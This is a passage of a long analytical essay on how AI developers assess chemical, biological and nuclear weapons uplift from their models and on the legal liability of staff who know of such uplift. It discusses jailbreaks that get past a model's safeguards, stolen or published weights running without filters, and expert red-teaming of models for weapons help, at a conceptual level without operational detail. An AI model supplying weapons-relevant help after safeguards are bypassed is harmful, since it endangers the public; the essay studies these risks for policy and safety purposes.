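If the harm *L* is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of that harm, the company should apply them once the probability *p* exceeds 1 ÷ (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. Nobody knows the real values, but *L* is very large for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, so the right threshold is probably far below 50%.

A reader can therefore learn from a "High" rating what OpenAI did about the risk, but much less about how likely the company thought the uplift was. An engineer there who reads the rating learns that her employer takes the possibility seriously, but not that the model gives uplift. That difference matters when a court or a professional body asks what she knew.

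OpenAI rates biological and chemical risk together, but it concentrates on biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. If a model were good at chemistry but mediocre at biology, OpenAI might notice the chemical risk too late.

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, when it could not rule out the relevant uplift for Claude Opus 4 and released the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI repeated the reasoning for GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. The safeguards are costly and annoy legitimate customers, which weakens any criticism that developers use such ratings to advertise how powerful their products are.

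### Claude Opus 5.5: one threshold reached, one not

Anthropic's finding for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, sounds more definite. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it does not reach CB-2.

The finding on CB-1 is less firm than it sounds. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to give significant help with known weapons, so it treated Opus 5.5 the same way. One of those models was Mythos 5.1, and in its summary of that model Anthropic admitted that it was hard to say with full confidence whether *any* model passed the threshold. *CB Threat Models* gives the assessment for Mythos Preview, an even older model, as "likely crossed". Each comparison may be sound, but if the first model in the series gave novices little real help, comparing later models with it would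 not reveal the mistake, though a new laboratory trial with a 2026 model might.

Anthropic also clears models by comparing them with others. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. It reasoned that Haiku 5.5 couldn't have reached CB-2 because stronger models hadn't. This works if the relevant abilities rise and fall together, but they don't entirely. Haiku did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic said that Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design anything and to complete long research tasks. That answer is reasonable, but Anthropic could give it only because it had tested Haiku directly.

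For CB-2, the case rests mainly on expert red-teaming. Opus 5.5 scored about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and the experts found that it still had the same weaknesses:

- It struggled to produce genuinely new ideas.
- It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts.
- It made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

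The last weakness is a good reason to think that the model can't replace a specialist, since a team without one wouldn't catch the errors. But specialists would catch them, so the model might still help a team that already has some. The result therefore depends heavily on the new wording of CB-2. It could also change quickly. A later model might rely less on abstracts without being more original, and the experts would then have to decide how much originality the threshold requires.

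### What the model can do and what a stranger can obtain

Anthropic ran these tests on the underlying model, without the extra safeguards in its products, and most of OpenAI's experts and testers used a helpful-only version. Testing only the finished product would show a company whether its filters worked at the time of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model tested only with safeguards can look less dangerous than it would be after somebody found a jailbreak, a way of getting past them.

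Suppose a model without safeguards raises novices' success on a stand-in task from 10% to 16%, and safeguards would stop nine in ten people who seek that help. With the safeguards, the average uplift falls from 6 percentage points to 0.6, but the one in ten who gets through still gains the full 6 points and is probably more persistent than the other nine. To judge the public product, the company therefore needs to know who gets through as well as how many.

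Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and all three have automated filters against requests for help with weapons. Only Opus 5.5 also has broader restrictions on dual-use biology research, so a stranger may get more help on some dual-use questions from a weaker model than from Opus 5.5. Anthropic's reason for the difference is that the smaller models are well below Opus 5.5 at the skills needed for new weapons. The policy makes sense as long as that estimate is right.

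Filters help only while the company controls the model. Anyone who steals a copy of its weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the filters. A developer that publishes the weights also gives up that control, and McCaslin and colleagues note that this is often irreversible. In both cases, the relevant test is the one run without safeguards.

A company whose model is rated dangerous needs good security, but outsiders find that security very hard to check. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, a critic argues that the company's security standard is vague and that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

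The company must then decide whether to release the model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be "low but not negligible". It published no figure, so readers can't tell how much risk it would have refused to accept.

### Nuclear and radiological tests

Whoever marks a test has to know the right answers. In biology and chemistry, enough of the science is public for a company to hire specialists and write a test. But in the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and people need a security clearance to see it. A tester without a clearance can't tell a correct answer from plausible nonsense, and if the model were right, the transcript might contain information that the company could not lawfully share. More of the basic science is public for radiological weapons,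 but governments restrict much of what they know about how well materials are protected and how an attack might unfold.

Developers therefore need a government's help. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists can check a model's answers against what they know. Outsiders see very little of this work, and even the company may learn only the general result.

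Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds do not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists both as subjects for further research but sets no threshold for them. Yet the Amazon study found material uplift only for radiological weapons, though that finding was uncertain. A threshold limited to chemical and biological weapons would miss such uplift.

### What developers publish

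A reader can assess a company's decision only if the company describes its tests. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some apply only in certain cases, depending on whether people or a model graded the answers and whether there was a human baseline, so a single test has to meet 22 or 23 of them.

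| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and marking | How many questions there were; who or what marked them, and how well markers agreed |
| Drawing out the model's ability | Which version the testers used; which safeguards were active |
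| The model's performance | Average or best scores, and how uncertain they are |
| The baseline | Who the human participants were and how they performed, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong; how long staff had to study results before release; any notable disagreements |

The last group is the most useful for deciding whether people at a company took reasonable care. Without it, the public would have no way to know if the staff had two days to study the results, or if one of the company's own experts thought the model was too dangerous.

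If some details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. They also make clear that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test itself. A developer could therefore get full marks for a thorough report on a useless test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which was published too late for them to follow. Each report included useful details that the others left out. All three provided too little sample test material and too little detail about the exact conditions under which testers questioned the model.

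ChatGPT agent's card, from the same summer, does well on several of the criteria. OpenAI gives the number of questions in two of its main tests, names the model that marked the long answers, describes the 19 scientists behind one baseline, and warns that its confidence intervals may be too narrow for small tests. But it doesn't identify the people who averaged 40% on the virology set, and the biology section gives no score that would have ruled out the High rating.

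### Who checks the developer

Many outside testers work at the developer's invitation. SecureBio used ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform, and two of its virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it. Their findings appear in OpenAI's own document. Such testing is much better than no outside check, since SecureBio reported abilities that OpenAI might have preferred to play down. But invited testers can't insist on more time, and the developer decides what to publish.

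Government institutes have more standing and can handle secrets. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, the center's job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating AI abilities that could threaten national security. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

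Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several American companies, so its access depends on the US government as well as the companies. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities judged them secure. The government reversed this in October, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models. But when a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An institute that loses access for even a few weeks could miss the period before a release, when its findings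 are most useful.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine the most capable models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) presents the accord as a move away from government review and towards what the president called "self-policing".

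The accord is a single page. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
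4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies to "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The phrase "areas like" could include nuclear and radiological weapons, but a company that ignored those weapons could still claim to have kept its promise.

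The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That is a narrower question than whether a model gives uplift. If a company sets its threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, an auditor might confirm that the company ran every planned test and applied every required safeguard, even though strangers could be getting substantial help from its models. A good auditor might also object to the threshold, but the four promises don't require that.

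Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. STREAM could save them some of that work, at least in deciding what to publish. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. A few days later, according to CNA, the new body said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Those reports could show that somebody had broken through a company's safeguards, but not that testers had found uplift before a release, because a worrying test result is not a security incident.

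## When the law treats a contribution as knowing

Everyone who reads a test report about uplift learns something about the model. Whether their later work is then a knowing contribution in law depends on which facts they have to know. There are three candidates:

- *Helping*: that other people will use what the practitioner makes or tells them.
- *Weapons relevance*: that it would be useful for a CBRN weapon.
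- *The recipient's plan*: that a particular person or group intends to make or use such a weapon.

The engineer who improved her model's performance in biology knew from the start that she was helping its users. Since the testers' report, she has also known that some of that help is relevant to weapons. She still knows nothing about any user's plans, and hardly anyone else at her company does either, except perhaps the staff who review suspicious conversations.

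### Four federal statutes

No known federal statute specifically makes it a crime to provide uplift through AI, so American prosecutors would have to rely on older weapons laws. The main ones are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Section | What it forbids | What the helper must know |
|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Knowingly assisting a foreign state or an organisation to develop, acquire or keep a biological weapon | That he is assisting, and that the state or organisation wants a weapon |
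| 229(a)(2) | Knowingly assisting any person, "in any way", to develop, acquire or use a chemical weapon | That he is assisting and, on the natural reading, that the person is after a chemical weapon |
| 832(a) | Knowingly giving material support to the nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" | That his support goes to a weapons programme; the support itself can be as ordinary as money |
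| 842(p)(2)(A) | Teaching or distributing information about making or using such weapons, with the intent that it serve a federal crime of violence | No particular recipient's plan, because he must intend the crime himself |
| 842(p)(2)(B) | Teaching a person about such weapons, or giving that person information about them, knowing that he intends to use it for a federal crime of violence | That this recipient has such a plan |

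Under each of these provisions, the engineer would have to know about a recipient's plan or intend a crime herself, so knowing that a model gives uplift is not enough.

The biological statute covers assistance to "a foreign state or any organization", which leaves out help to a lone individual, even though most uplift studies are about lone novices. The chemical statute covers help to anyone. Violators face any term of years in prison, or death or life imprisonment if somebody dies. The U.S. Attorney General can also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, under the lower civil standard of proof.

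Section 832 covers support for a foreign terrorist power, which the U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* (2018) defines as either a designated terrorist organisation or a state that the US government has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. The section doesn't specify whether the helper must know that the recipient has that status. Section 2339B, which covers support for terrorist groups, does specify this, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the omission in section 832. Section 832 also makes it a crime to develop or possess a radiological weapon without lawful authority. That part doesn't specify a state of mind or mention helpers.

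Prosecutors could fill some of these gaps with section 2339A, which makes it a crime to provide material support "knowing or intending" that somebody will use it to prepare or commit a listed offence. The list includes violations of sections 175 and 229. The U.S. Code defines support to include services, expert advice based on scientific or technical knowledge, and training in "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A chatbot that explains how cells divide gives general knowledge, while one that works out why a particular user's experiment failed comes closer to giving expert advice. It's uncertain whether a court would treat that answer as a service the developer provided. Even if it did, the developer would have committed the crime only if it knew or intended that somebody would use the answer for a listed offence.

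Congress has required less than actual knowledge in other provisions. A person who transfers certain dangerous agents commits an offence if he "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient is unregistered. Another section uses "reasonable grounds to believe" for harbouring people who have committed weapons offences. Since neither phrase appears in the provisions on assistance, a court would probably conclude that Congress meant to require actual knowledge there.

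### A teacher and his pupil

The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Arthur* (2025) shows how section 842(p)(2)(B) works. It appears to be one of the first prosecutions under the provision, which was then 26 years old. Christopher Arthur sold manuals on wartime tactics, including improvised explosives. After a fatal incident involving one of his customers, FBI agents found fourteen live pipe bombs in the customer's home that matched the ones in the manuals. The FBI then sent Arthur an informant, who said that federal agents would probably return to the informant's house and he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to fortify the house against them, partly with explosives.

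A jury convicted Arthur, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching. That charge rested on what he taught the informant. Prosecutors did not base it on the manuals, even though a customer had built bombs like the ones they described. Arthur had sold the manuals to the public, but he had heard the informant's plan. (The informant presumably had no such plan, but Arthur's appeal did not raise that point. He challenged the statute itself under the First Amendment.)

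The Fourth Circuit upheld the statute by two votes to one because the knowledge requirement narrows it so much. The teacher must know, *at the time of the teaching*, that a specific person intends to use the information for a violent crime. The majority gave the example of someone who sends a book on bomb-making to ten people and later hears from one of them that he plans an attack. The sender has not violated this provision because he finished teaching before he learned of the plan.

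Releasing a model's weights to the public looks much like sending out that book, since the developer can't take the copies back. Running a chatbot is different because the company answers every new question. Suppose an employee reads a conversation in which a user describes a planned attack, and the company lets the user keep asking questions. The later answers come after the company has learned of the plan, so under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning the statute could cover them, if a court accepted that the company itself distributes the information when its model answers.

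The statute requires less than the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a helper must intend to further the crime. The majority thought this difference did not matter for the First Amendment. But it quoted an earlier ruling that the Amendment may, in some contexts, bar liability when a speaker merely foresaw or knew that someone "could" misuse the information. A law that punished practitioners for publishing a useful model because misuse was foreseeable might therefore violate the First Amendment. Courts have not settled how far to treat a model or its answers as speech.

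### A wider meaning of knowledge

Export-control law covers people who would not be guilty under these statutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Section 772.1 of the regulations defines knowledge to include positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, as well as "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness when people consciously disregard facts they know or willfully avoid facts.

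NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes how officials have begun to use the full definition. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to China, and BIS's part of the settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know" as well as what it actually knew. NYU Compliance & Enforcement traces the high-probability wording in the export rules to 1996 and a matching definition in American anti-bribery law to 1988, where it covers companies that pay an agent without asking where the money goes.

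In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" in the definition with "more likely than not" and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known. These changes would have brought export control much closer to a negligence standard. The old wording was still in use two decades later, so an exporter must actually be aware of the high probability.

No number goes with "high", and for AI the result depends heavily on which probability a court looks at. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of seeking a weapon:

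P(at least one user seeks a weapon) = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The developer is practically certain that some user will try to build a weapon, although the probability for any particular user is 0.0001%. If the relevant circumstance were that some user wants a weapon, every large developer would have knowledge under section 772.1. But export rules normally apply to a transaction with a particular customer or for a particular use, and the probability for most customers is tiny.

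Section 744.6 applies this definition to people as well as goods. It requires "U.S. persons", who include American citizens wherever they live, to get a licence before they support certain weapons programmes, even if nothing they handle is under export control. BIS defines support to include shipping or transferring an item "you know will be used" for one of the listed purposes, and helping somebody else to do so. Support also includes performing a contract, service or job that one knows *may* assist such a purpose. A scientist can therefore need a licence even if she isn't sure that her work will help the programme. BIS sometimes notifies people that they need a licence, but under the rule they must comply even if they haven't been notified.

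### The 2025 statement on training AI models

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied these rules to AI training on 13 May 2025. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a group of countries that includes China, or in Macau. The statement lists three activities that may need a licence:

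1. exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign data-centre provider, that the exporter knows will use them to train models for parties headquartered in those places;
2. transferring chips that such a provider already has, for the same use;
3. giving any support, or performing "any contract, service, or employment", as a U.S. person who knows that it will or may assist such training.

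The third could apply to an individual engineer who sells no chips and works for a foreign company.

The statement doesn't make clear what she has to know. The sentence introducing the list refers to knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". The three items refer only to knowledge that the training is for a party headquartered in one of the listed places. Read alone, they would cover an American who helped a Chinese hospital train a model to read X-rays.

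Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* proposes combining the two in sequence. A person should first ask whether the chips or support will help train a model for a party in one of these countries. If so, that is a red flag, and she has to look further and ask whether she has knowledge, in the wide sense, that someone will use the model for weapons or military intelligence. The National Law Review's *BIS Issues Four Key Updates on Advanced Computing and AI Export Controls* (2025) also ties the restriction to those uses. This reading fits the introductory sentence better than a general ban would, though Morrison Foerster warns that BIS might bring a case against someone who ignored the red flag.

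Suppose an American specialist in training models takes a contract with a data-centre company in Singapore. She learns that the customer is headquartered in China and wants a biology model. If the customer runs hospitals and the training data is patient records, she has checked the red flag and found little cause for concern. But suppose the customer shares an address with a military laboratory, nobody will tell her what the model is for, and her manager has asked her to stop raising the issue. Then she may well be aware of a high probability that the model has a weapons use, and she should not continue without a licence.

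The manager's request is an example of what BIS calls self-blinding. The statement warns that exporters and those who transfer goods "may not self-blind to avoid license requirements". BIS's older guidance on knowing one's customer gives the example of a company that tells its salespeople to keep customers from discussing how they will use a product. If an engineer doesn't know how a customer will use a product because her company told customers not to say, the company can't rely on her ignorance.

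WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the statement is guidance, not a regulation, but that it still gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. This is convincing up to a point, since a company that has read the statement can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger. But BIS's general finding that training *could* enable weapons does not make it highly probable that a particular customer wants them.

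As far as is known, BIS has not withdrawn or replaced the statement. BIS issued it on the day it announced that it would rescind a broader Biden administration rule, which it promised to replace. The regulations behind the statement remain in place. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* reproduces the part containing the definition as it stood on 11 August 2026. Because the statement is only guidance, BIS could revise it without following the procedure for changing a regulation. BIS can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, for training such models, even if they have broken no rule.

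The statement covers help with training a model *for* certain parties, so it leaves out most of what uplift studies examine. The three listed activities don't include an American company training a model in the United States for its own public chatbot, however much the chatbot helps novices. If the specialist in Singapore is covered, it is because of who her client is and what the client wants, which can be decided without measuring uplift.

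### Deliberate ignorance

Criminal courts have long refused to acquit people who arranged not to find out. The Supreme Court set out the elements of willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. A company in Hong Kong had copied SEB's fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its own product infringed any patents without telling him that it was a copy. The Court held that causing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge of the infringement, and that willful blindness can stand in for knowledge if two conditions hold:

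1. The defendant subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The Court took the doctrine of willful blindness from criminal law. A person is willfully blind only if he believes a fact is probably true and acts to avoid confirming it, and the Court found enough evidence of both. It rejected the lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk would have been enough. Somebody who sees a risk and doesn't investigate may be reckless, but that alone doesn't make him willfully blind.

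Suppose a safety manager reads early results, thinks the next model almost certainly gives novices uplift, and cancels the remaining tests so that nobody can prove it. He meets both conditions, and a court could treat him as knowing that the model gives uplift. If he cancels the tests because the budget has run out, he doesn't meet the second condition, because he hasn't acted to avoid the answer. A colleague who never considered biological risks meets neither condition, although she might be negligent.

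The engineer whose company withholds test results from its staff isn't willfully blind either, because someone else decided what she could see. Her legal position would be much worse if she turned down an offer to read them because she suspected what they contained.

The export rules are stricter than *Global-Tech*. They count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and BIS can prove that awareness by, for example, showing that the person avoided the facts. *Global-Tech* requires a prosecutor or plaintiff to prove deliberate avoidance separately. Someone who believes that a customer very probably wants a weapon, and goes ahead without taking steps to avoid confirming it, could meet the export definition of knowledge but not the *Global-Tech* test.

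Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge of the specific fact that a statute requires the defendant to know. Even if a court treats the safety manager as knowing that the model gives uplift, he doesn't know that any particular user plans an attack. Under section 842(p)(2)(B), a prosecutor would need evidence that he avoided learning what a user planned, for example by ordering staff not to open conversations that an automated filter had marked as probable attack planning.

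### Two suppliers of dual-use chemicals

Courts have convicted people for supplying ordinary commercial products to others who used them to kill. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, the owner of Tesch & Stabenow, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a senior technician, Joachim Drosihn. The firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to concentration camps, where the SS used it to murder prisoners. The camps also had a real use for pesticide, so the prosecution could not rely on the supply alone and had to prove that the defendants knew the SS would use the gas to kill people.

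Tesch and Weinbacher denied it. A former employee testified that he had seen a business trip report in which Tesch described discussing the use of gas on human beings. There was no such direct evidence against Weinbacher, but the prosecution argued that he ran the firm during Tesch's long absences and must have seen the same papers and orders. The court convicted both men and sentenced them to death. It gave no written reasons, but it could not have convicted them on that charge without finding that they knew.

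The court acquitted Drosihn, and its decision probably depended on his influence over the gas supply as well as on what he knew. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had told it to consider whether Drosihn could influence or prevent the supply, because knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he couldn't.

That reasoning applies less clearly to the engineer. Like Drosihn, who had no part in deciding on the sales, she can't decide whether her company releases its model, but she did make the model better at the very thing that worries the testers. If she knew that an identified customer wanted a weapon and kept improving the model for him, she would be contributing through her own work.

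In the 1980s Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of a chemical with civilian uses, which Iraq turned into chemical weapons. Iraqi forces used such weapons against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In December 2005 the district court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The court of appeal raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the case had taken too long.

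The Dutch courts found that van Anraat knew Iraq was using his chemicals to make poison gas. The court of appeal also found that he was aware Iraq would, in the ordinary course of events, use the gas, because the regime was already well known to be ruthless. That knowledge was enough to convict him of complicity in war crimes, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he wanted anyone to die. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide, which involved the same chemical, because the evidence did not show that he knew of an intention to destroy the Kurds as a group.

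Dutch law can also treat someone as acting intentionally if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of a result. A practitioner in the Netherlands might therefore be guilty where an American court would call them reckless.

These cases show that the supplier of a dual-use product can still be guilty. The pesticide and industrial chemicals had lawful uses, but their suppliers were imprisoned or hanged. In both cases, the supplier kept dealing with an identified buyer, which is much closer to selling a specialised model to one client after learning what the client wants it for than to running a chatbot for millions of strangers.

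### General services that some users abuse

The developers of public chatbots will probably prefer to compare themselves with social media companies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and had done too little to remove it. The relatives sued under a civil statute that makes people liable if they aid and abet certain terrorist acts by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

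The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It accepted for the purposes of the case that they knew Islamic State supporters were among their users. But the companies had given the group no special treatment, and their services had no close connection to the nightclub attack. Their recommendation algorithms matched any content with any user likely to be interested in it. The Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and it weighed knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one could make up for weaker evidence of the other.

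Two later rulings went the same way. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico claimed that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. The Court held unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because even if the makers knew that some dealers broke the law and did little about it, Mexico had not shown that they joined in the illegal sales and sought to make them succeed. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Court held that an internet provider isn't liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it keeps serving people it knows are infringing. The provider must have intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

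Together these rulings make it hard to sue a general AI company for aiding a user's crime just because it knew some users would misuse its model. They don't settle everything, for three reasons.

A chatbot composes its own answer to a user's question, rather than only hosting what other people have written, and it adjusts its advice if the user says what has gone wrong. The Court in *Taamneh* relied on the platforms' passivity, and a judge might find it hard to call a model passive after reading many pages of its advice to an attacker.

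Second, under the *Taamneh* opinion, a company could still be liable if it provides ordinary services in an unusual way, or if it sells a terrorist group goods so dangerous that the sale could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. A model that a company has rated as able to help novices with a known weapon might be dangerous enough. But the company would still have to supply it to a group it knew about, and a stranger who opens an account under a false name doesn't meet that condition.

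Third, these rulings interpret particular laws, and Congress can write different ones. Under the reasoning in *Cox*, a copyright case, even knowledge about an identified customer is not enough for liability. But section 842(p)(2)(B) makes it an offence to teach an identified person how to use a weapon while knowing that he intends to use it for violence. Lawyers who advise AI companies from the copyright and platform cases alone could miss this offence, which is the most relevant one when a user announces his plans. These rulings also don't prevent an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't depend on knowledge.

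### People who test for dangerous abilities

Testers seem to be in the worst position, because they deliberately get a model to produce weapons-relevant help and then judge how good it is. They know more than anyone else in the company about how relevant that help is to weapons. Their defence is that they do this to protect people.

The U.S. biological weapons statute defines a weapon by its purpose, as something held "for other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". According to a note to the 1990 Act that created the offence, Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research. A tester who keeps a harmless stand-in organism for a laboratory trial has both a protective and a research purpose. If she only asks a model questions and reads the answers, she doesn't possess an agent.

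A tester with a peaceful purpose still commits an offence if she possesses an agent of a type, or in a quantity, that the purpose doesn't reasonably justify. "Reasonably" makes the test partly objective, so a tester who made something dangerous to find out whether a model's instructions worked could not rely only on her good intentions. Similarly, chemicals intended for protection fall outside the definition of a chemical weapon only if their types and quantities fit that purpose.

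Section 842(p) is less of a problem. A tester who sends a transcript to a colleague is distributing information about a weapon, but the colleague isn't planning a crime, and the tester neither thinks he is nor wants him to commit one. If she posted the transcript online, she still wouldn't know that any particular reader planned a crime. Posting it would be reckless, and her employer would have good reason to dismiss her, but a prosecutor could not easily charge her under section 842(p).

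Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge is legally riskier because the Atomic Energy Act sets a lower standard than knowledge. It makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with "reason to believe" that somebody will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A tester without a clearance can't check whether a model's answer contains restricted data, so working with government specialists protects her legally and also makes her results more accurate.

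Sending results abroad can also require an export licence if a transcript contains controlled technology, and sharing that technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. A tester who is trying to prevent harm is very unlikely to be supporting a weapons programme, but her purpose doesn't remove a licence requirement that depends on the information itself. An American company that wants a foreign government institute to check its results may need legal advice before it sends the most sensitive ones.

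On the day BIS issued its AI training statement, it also warned companies that using certain advanced Chinese chips could break export rules. As WilmerHale explains, the agency said it would not pursue people who obtain such a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation. None of the four weapons statutes contains an equivalent provision for evaluators of AI models. Evaluators have to rely on the knowledge and intent requirements and on the exceptions for peaceful purposes. These probably protect an honest evaluator, but she could still face an investigation.

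Under these criminal statutes, a company mostly does not make itself safer by avoiding tests, even though testers' reports give it knowledge. A report that a model helps novices contains nothing about any user's plan, so it does not supply the knowledge a prosecutor would usually lack. Cancelling the test when the result seems obvious could itself become evidence of willful blindness. Testing does give the company more to explain if it later supplies the model to a customer it has reason to suspect, but it should not supply the model in that case anyway.

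## What reasonable care would require

Suppose somebody makes a weapon with help from the engineer's model and kills people with it. Nobody at her company had heard of him, so the criminal statutes on assistance probably don't apply to her or the company. The victims' families could still sue for negligence, because they wouldn't need to show that anyone knew what the attacker planned. They would have to prove four things:

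- *Duty*: the company owed the victims reasonable care.
- *Breach*: it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- *Causation*: the breach led to the deaths, and closely enough for the law to count it.
- *Damage*: the victims suffered a kind of harm that courts compensate.

Damage is easy to prove once people have died. Before then, people usually have no claim, because courts rarely compensate them for exposure to a risk.

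Duty is harder to establish. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of a 2024 AI bill, cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The company would reply that it has no duty to protect strangers from a criminal it doesn't control, and courts often accept that argument. But the families would be complaining about the company's own decision to build a model and offer it to the public. A court would probably find a duty on that ground, though no known court has decided the point for an AI-assisted weapon.

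### The attacker's crime

Causation is the hardest of the four to prove, because the attacker's own decision to kill people comes between the company's conduct and the deaths.

The families have to show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the company's negligence. Uplift studies could provide some evidence. If p₀ and p₁ are again the success rates without and with the model, and the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of assisted successes that depended on the model is:

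(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = 1 − (1 ÷ ratio)

In a civil case, the families must show a probability above one half that the model caused the harm, so on this evidence alone it must have more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Some American courts have used the same test when people blamed a chemical for an illness. Hong's team estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, which gives a probability of about 30%, and the families would lose. Zhang's study of novices working at a computer found a ratio of roughly 3.4, which gives about 71%. An attack requires both desk planning and hands-on work, so each side could find an expert to defend its preferred figure.

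A log of the attacker's conversations would be much better evidence than either study. It might show that he had been stuck for weeks until the model found his mistake. The company could still argue that a rival's chatbot would have given him the same help. If the company's fault was skipping a study, the families would have to show that the study would have found the uplift and that a careful company would then have added safeguards strong enough to stop this attacker.

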